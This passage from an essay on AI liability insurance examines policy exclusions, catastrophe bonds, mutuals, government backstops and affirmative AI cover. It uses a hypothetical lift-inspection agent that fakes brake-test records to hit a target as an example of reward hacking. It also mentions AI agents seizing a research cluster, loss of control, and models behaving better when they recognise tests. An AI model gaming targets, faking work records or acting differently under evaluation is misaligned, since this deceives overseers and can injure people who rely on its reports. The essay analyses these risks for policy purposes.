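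If he wins, the insurers may turn to ISO's exclusion CG 40 47. An owner could argue that the injury did not arise out of its AI, because the grid would have failed even with 39 buildings, so no single agent was a but-for cause. The insurer seems to have the better argument, since the exclusion does not specify whose AI must be involved, and there would have been no power cut without the 40 agents together.

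Cyber insurance wording also fits this accident badly. Nobody broke into a computer, no agent exceeded its permissions, and every system worked, so a policy that covers break-ins and system failures would probably pay nothing for the owners' own losses. A property insurer that relied on the London clause LMA5400 would also struggle to find an unauthorised act or an error to exclude.

The retentions could then remove any remaining cover. If the court divides the $2 million equally, each owner owes $50,000, and with a $50,000 retention on every policy, no insurer pays anything. In a state that makes each wrongdoer liable for the whole amount, the man could collect the $2 million from one owner, whose insurer would pay most of it and try to recover shares from the other 39 owners.

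Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is "an open question" how policies should treat harm from interacting agents. One way to avoid the question is to insure the person or business that might be hurt. A shop with cover for power cuts can claim without finding out which agent overloaded the grid, though its insurer would still face thousands of such claims at once.

### Losses beyond any policy limit

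Alignment researchers also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Policy wording matters much less in such a disaster, because even a policy with no AI exclusion pays only up to its limit. Trout and colleagues found specialised AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. They think private insurers could, with difficulty, bear a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, and as a rule of thumb they treat anything above $50 billion as too large for private insurers. For comparison, they put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion. Nobody can insure against human extinction, because no insurers or claimants would survive it.

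*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that, in the filing for its first public share sale, Anthropic told investors there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the same filing, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s* (Nolan, 2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the filing isn't a forecast, but its account of insurers' capacity agrees with what Aon has said.

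### Developers insuring themselves

A developer that cannot buy enough insurance can set money aside. In October 2025 Insurance Journal relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered "self-insurance" with investors' money and had discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another source said the amount was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits the company faced.

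Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era risks. A developer can write its captive's policy without an AI exclusion. But one large claim can empty an underfunded captive, and the captive's money comes from the same company that faces the claim. Anthropic has already had to use some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and a catastrophe would cost far more.

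### A mutual insurer for developers

Developers could also pool their money in a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) argues that such an insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and share safety research. Each developer would have a financial reason to object if a rival was careless. Trout and colleagues cite Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that helped the American nuclear industry police itself. Dattani and Trout both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and might benefit from a larger market.

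A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would give developers a stronger reason to join. If a catastrophe bankrupted the responsible company, the other developers in the scheme would share the remaining liability. More money would be available for victims, and the companies might form a mutual to protect themselves. One objection is that careful companies would pay for a reckless one. Supporters regard this as the source of the incentive, but the incentive works only if members can find out what their rivals are doing and make them change it.

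A mutual would also have very few members, and they build similar systems. If the same weakness affected several members' systems, the mutual would face its largest claims when its members were least able to contribute. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with traditional insurers but do not expect those insurers to supply most of the money.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors hold far more money than insurers do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

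The proposal's calculation rests on a guess that the expected loss is 2% of the fund each year. It adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, which brings the yearly fee to 10% to 14% of the fund. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, at most 1% of the losses from a $50 billion catastrophe. AI Frontiers expects the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

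The bond also needs a trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. With a measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, the bond would pay quickly but perhaps at the wrong time. OpenAI's agents took full control of one of its research clusters in July 2026, which might have set off such a trigger although the attack injured nobody, while a slower disaster might never set it off. Leung and colleagues think the lack of an accepted trigger is why no AI catastrophe bonds exist yet.

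AI Frontiers accepts that a disaster large enough to trigger the bonds would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose on both. It suggests they could bet against technology shares at the same time. That might work for hedge funds, but needing this hedge makes the bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds, whose main appeal is that storms have little to do with the stock market. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

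### A government backstop

Most proposals rely on the government as a backstop for the largest losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests three layers: compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federally backed reinsurance for extreme ones. The nearest model is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers provide about $500 million in its first layer, the nuclear industry collectively provides about $13 billion in its second, and the government backs both.

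The usual objection to a government backstop is that companies take more risks when taxpayers will pay for the consequences. Leung and colleagues rate this danger higher for a backstop than for any other arrangement they compare, and doubt that politicians will create one before a disaster forces them to. Trout and colleagues reply that the government would have to help after a catastrophe anyway, and that if it commits in advance, it can demand premiums and safety measures in return.

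The United States created its terrorism backstop only after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers suddenly added terrorism exclusions. Construction projects stalled and airlines could not fly without cover. Insurers could spare the economy a similar shock by excluding AI catastrophes now, which Trout and colleagues recommend as a minimum. But if no other cover replaces what insurers exclude, the victims bear the loss.

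The terrorism programme leaves insurers with part of each loss, so they still have a reason to price the risk properly. According to AI Frontiers, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Trout and colleagues suggest using an AI-enabled attack as one of these scenarios, which would be a cheap way to estimate insurers' exposure. However, the programme covers only acts that people commit to coerce the public or influence the government, so it would not pay for losses caused by an AI system that escaped control without anyone directing it.

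## Do policies written for AI define the harm better?

A lift maintenance firm that has lost its AI cover needs a replacement policy, not a catastrophe bond, to pay when its AI agent records a brake test that never took place and a passenger breaks a leg. Several insurers now sell affirmative coverage for AI. To write such a policy, an insurer has to state what makes it pay, known as the trigger.

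The events that trigger coverage vary a great deal from policy to policy. Insurers seldom publish the contracts, so most of the public evidence about these triggers comes from web pages and press releases. Sellers advertise what they cover and rarely list what they exclude. Any comparison is therefore based on what sellers promise in public, as is the count by Leung and colleagues.

### Missing a target

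The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 through a product called aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes several versions. A developer can insure a guarantee it gives its customers, a business can insure its own losses from a model it uses, and either can buy cover for lawsuits over matters such as discrimination or copyright.

Munich Re also offers performance cover with Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, for losses of up to €15 million. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, the policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target written into the contract. A developer might promise to value houses to within 10% of the sale price, or to catch 95% of defects on a production line. Before offering cover, the insurer compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

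A target like this avoids most of the disputes that the exclusions can cause. The insurer and the customer don't have to decide whether the model is generative, because Munich Re insures any statistical method that learns from data, including the timber merchant's regression. They also don't have to find out why the model failed. Reinsurance News calls the structure "parametric-like", meaning that the insurer can settle a claim from measured results without a long investigation.

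The policy can only be as good as its target. Suppose the lift agent's developer guarantees that 98% of visits will end with a complete test record, and insures that guarantee. The agent reaches 100% by making up passing results. This is a textbook case of reward hacking, but the insurer owes nothing because the agent met the agreed target.

The developer could choose a better target, for example that 98% of the brakes the agent passes will also pass a technician's test. The false records would then appear as a shortfall. Most of Mosaic's examples also check the model against an independent result, such as the price a house actually sells for.

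A system can meet a good target and still miss rare dangers. An inspection system that finds 97% of all defects beats its 95% target, but it might find every scratch and overlook most cracked brake hoses. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent losses of low severity. That description fits a bank's small losses from missed fraud much better than a passenger's broken leg.

### Making a mistake

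Armilla, which sells insurance on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, uses a looser trigger. It described its original policy, launched in April 2025, as covering an AI system's failure "to perform as intended". Insurance Business' *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch AI liability insurance* also lists drift and "deviations from expected AI behavior". FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that the policy now extends to "AI agent failures", such as incorrect decisions and improper use of tools, and includes traditional general liability cover.

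"As intended" is very close to how alignment researchers define misalignment. The lift firm wanted working brakes and the agent pursued complete logs, so the agent did not perform as the firm intended. Nobody keeps a brake log for its own sake, so it would seem a poor answer if the insurer replied that the firm asked only for complete logs in its written instructions.

"Expected" is a riskier word for the customer than "intended". If the developer had published the rate at which its model falsely reports finished work, an insurer could argue that one more false report was expected behaviour. A buyer who is offered both words should ask for "intended".

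A customer with several policies also has to know which one pays. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises buyers to ask if a policy defines how to decide whether AI caused a loss. In February 2026, Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer began selling a package with rules for dividing losses between policies. Chaucer's cyber and technology cover applies to breaches and system outages, while Armilla's policy covers harmful model behaviour "where no cyber event has occurred".

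The rules should help with an ordinary wrong answer. They may help less if an agent uses a password that nobody gave it, since this could be both model behaviour and a cyber event. Trout and colleagues note that insurers still define "cyber event" in different ways. A customer with the whole package should still be covered by one policy or the other.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and an independent audit. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's policies cover harm caused by an AI agent, such as a sales agent exposing personal data or an assistant misquoting tax information. The voice technology company ElevenLabs announced that it was the first to obtain cover backed by AIUC-1, and that the cover extends to its agents' actions as well as their words.

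Testudo, another company that sells on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, covers other people's claims "arising from AI-generated outputs", according to FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*. A false entry in a brake log is an output, but the passenger was hurt because the agent skipped a test. Coverage could depend on whether the claim arose from the entry or the skipped test, although a court that reads "arising from" broadly would probably accept either.

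Much would also depend on how Testudo defines AI. Hopkins quotes a definition that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced with MIT and Testudo. It covers systems that create new content "in response to user prompts". If the policy uses similar words, an insurer could dispute a claim over an agent that runs every night without anyone prompting it.

### Buying back what the exclusion removed

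HSB, part of Munich Re, takes a simpler approach with a policy meant to fill the gaps that ISO's exclusions leave for small and midsized businesses. HSB's example is an AI-powered cleaning robot that runs into a customer. In *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, Jones describes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising from the business' AI usage".

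This trigger suits the lift firm because the firm only has to connect the broken leg to its own use of AI. The agent's score and the reason for the false record are irrelevant. The broad reading of "arising out of", which hurts policyholders when the phrase is in an exclusion, should help them here.

However, HSB's cover does not quite match what the exclusion removes. ISO's CG 40 47 applies no matter who used the AI, while HSB covers the business's own use. The subcontractor that left out the bolts in the public hall never used the contractor's AI tool. Its ordinary insurer might still refuse to pay because of that tool, and HSB might refuse because the subcontractor had not used it.

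The two policies can also overlap. If the cleaning robot's software cannot create content, CG 40 47 may not apply, and the ordinary insurer and HSB could argue over which pays first.

Jones reports that HSB's cover is available in every state, which suggests that the market has begun to replace the cover that exclusions remove. But the insurers that distribute it can approve limits of only up to $100,000 on their own authority. That might be enough for a small shop, but it would do little for a contractor facing $4 million of claims over a collapsed roof.

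The table compares the public descriptions. The last column is a judgement about the passenger's claim, and an unpublished exclusion could change any of the answers.

| Product | What makes the insurer pay | Announced limit | Checks on the AI | Agent fakes a brake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re and Mosaic | Model misses an agreed target | €15 million | Past predictions against real outcomes | Developer's guarantee pays only if the target reveals the false passes; the passenger's claim needs liability cover |
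| Armilla | AI does not perform as intended, or an agent errs | $25 million | Independent certification | Probably covered |
| AIUC | Agent causes harm | None given by ElevenLabs | AIUC-1 audit and tests | Probably covered |
| Testudo | Claim arises from AI output | $9.25 million | None described | Uncertain |
| HSB | Injury, damage or advertising injury arises from the firm's AI use | Distributors may approve up to $100,000 | None described | Covered |

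A measured target is the clearest test of harm, but only when the number captures that harm. The liability policies are vaguer but cover the injury itself. It would make sense for insurers to use test scores to set premiums and actual harm to decide whether to pay claims.

### British insurers change their existing policies

Some British insurers have begun to add express AI wording to the policies they already sell, so a business may not need a separate AI policy. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC (2026) announced changes to seven products, including technology E&O, professional liability, media and cyber policies. The new wording addresses hallucination, AI-generated content and model drift. Nick Line, the company's chief underwriting officer, called AI "an accelerant of existing risk" and said CFC preferred to be explicit about it.

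McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that CFC had added the wording to its intellectual property policy by September. CFC also says that its technology policy covers claims over biased decisions and over the failure of AI "to perform as intended", which is the same test that Armilla uses.

Beazley, a large specialist insurer, chose narrower triggers. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes two additions to the insurer's cyber policies. One covers allegations that a company's use of AI broke regulations. The other covers lost income when a company has to shut down an AI system because it is performing badly.

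If the lift firm discovered the false records and switched the agent off, the second addition might pay for the business the firm lost while technicians caught up. It would not pay the passenger, and it would pay nothing while the agent seemed to be working well, since a company shuts down a system only after noticing a problem.

A policy that expressly covers AI losses can also pay less than one that never mentions AI. Assured (2026), a broker, summarises a Financial Times report that QBE and Beazley had introduced sublimits, or lower caps within a policy, for some AI losses, including regulatory fines linked to AI misuse. Suppose a £5 million policy that never mentions AI would have paid a £1 million claim in full. A new policy that expressly covers the same claim, but only up to £250,000, would be clearer but pay £750,000 less.

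Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts these British insurers with American ones, which remain focused on exclusions. The contrast is useful but oversimplified, since HSB and Armilla both sell express AI cover in the United States, and the law firm Ropes & Gray reports that specialty insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, often decline risks from large language models because they consider them too unpredictable to price. Chubb tells buyers in a guide to AI insurance that policy wordings vary considerably in how they address AI losses.

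In July 2026, Trout and colleagues urged Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority to issue a notice encouraging or ordering insurers to end silent AI by a set date. Neither body appears to have acted on silent AI, so for now ending it is voluntary in Britain.

### Does AI need its own insurance?

Scholars disagree about how much to worry about insuring AI liability. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that these concerns will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that insurers will develop insurance that explicitly covers the rest, as they did for cyber risk.

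HSB began selling cover for injuries and property damage soon after ISO's exclusions threatened to remove it, which gives some support to the claim that the market fills gaps. The argument from silent coverage is weaker, because the exclusions are meant to end that coverage. It holds only as long as insurers leave the exclusions out of their policies.

Abraham and Sharkey also recommend treating different kinds of liability separately, so that a problem with one doesn't make all AI uninsurable. This seems right, because a robot that bumps into a customer is an easy case for an insurer, but a product that allegedly addicts children is much harder, as Meta has found.

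Henson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that existing policies do not typically cover mental and emotional harm, and that they also limit cover through narrow definitions of an "occurrence" and exclusions for intentional conduct. She wants insurers to develop specialised policies for injuries caused by algorithms. HSB's policy is a small step in this direction, since Jones lists mental anguish among the claims it can cover. But a specialised policy would not have helped Meta if it still required an accident.

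Anat Lior, who favours strict liability for AI, told Douglas that cyber insurance started from exclusions. She doubts that AI insurance will do the same, because AI is too general a technology. She would prefer insurers to adapt their existing policies as they learn more, but expects them to do so only after a major loss.

The thousands of state filings for AI exclusions count against her prediction, but the reports that insurers seldom use the forms they have filed support it. CFC's changes come closest to what she recommends, and CFC made them before any major loss.

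Trout and colleagues are the least patient with silent coverage, which they say leaves AI risk unpriced and spreads claims across so many kinds of policy that no insurer can see how much risk it has taken on or learn from its losses. They want common definitions that treat AI agents separately, and they want American regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they sell, how much they charge and how much they pay out.

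The main disagreement is over whether insurers have time to develop the market gradually. Abraham and Sharkey expect a gradual market to be good enough, because it was for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues think AI changes too fast for insurers to start small and wait for loss data, since the data will describe systems that nobody uses any more. Abraham and Sharkey's view looks sound for ordinary injuries, because a broken leg costs about the same whatever caused it, but Trout and colleagues are more persuasive about agents whose abilities change every few months.

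Several people in this debate have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for AIUC, and Lior is a consultant to Relm Insurance. Armilla cites a survey in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated generative AI cover, but buyers who say they need cover may not pay for it. These are reasons to give more weight to contracts and claims than to forecasts of demand, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

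### Can a policy make AI safer?

ISO's exclusion gives the lift firm no reason to test its agent, but a policy that covers AI could. Suppose the firm buys such a policy for $40,000 a year, and the insurer offers a $15,000 discount to firms that pay $10,000 for independent tests. The firm now has a reason to test even if its managers care only about money.

AIUC's policies are the clearest attempt to define the harm better, since the company told Fortune that its prices reflect how safe a system is. Before ElevenLabs obtained its cover, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores. They liken the difference to that between checking whether a car has brakes and measuring how far it takes to stop.

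Older kinds of insurance offer some encouragement. In 1894 American property insurers, worried about electrical fires, founded Underwriters Laboratories to write safety standards and test equipment against them. A century later it published a standard for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcs, and the national electrical code adopted the device in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The code and other improvements in homes may explain more of this roughly 27% drop than the insurers' work does.

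ISO also scores how well communities can fight fires, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. In 2021 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers have since become stricter. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. It found that companies that had hardened their systems, for instance by switching off unnecessary features, were about a sixth as likely to have an incident. Stronger login checks helped much less, and only when companies used them everywhere.

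These results link some precautions to fewer losses, but they don't show that insurers' conditions caused the improvement, since companies that harden their systems are probably careful in other ways too. They also suggest that an insurer can require the wrong precaution, or that the right one can be done badly. Trout and colleagues add that customers often answer security questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes on purpose, and that the answers describe only one moment in the year.

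Tests avoid the problem of dishonest customers, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as OpenAI and Apollo Research warned about their own results. If a certificate brings a discount, developers also have a reason to train their agents to pass the certifier's tests, whether or not this makes the agents safer, so a certified agent could still cause harm.

An insurer that pays claims has a reason to notice weak tests, because they cost it money. But ElevenLabs' announcement refers to "leading insurers" offering the cover, so the company that designs the tests may not bear most of the losses. A problem could also appear and disappear between tests. AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter, and OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within about a week.

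Conditions can also leave a customer uninsured. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers sometimes dispute claims when a customer's security certificate has lapsed, and they see certification as a similar safeguard for AI insurers. A lift firm that forgot to renew its certificate could lose cover for an accident that the certification audit would not have prevented.

For the lift firm, the most useful condition may be a simple re-test. Its insurer could require a technician to re-test one lift in every fifty, chosen at random after the agent has filed its records, and base the next year's premium on the results. The agent could not predict which records would be checked, and the re-test would show whether the brakes held.
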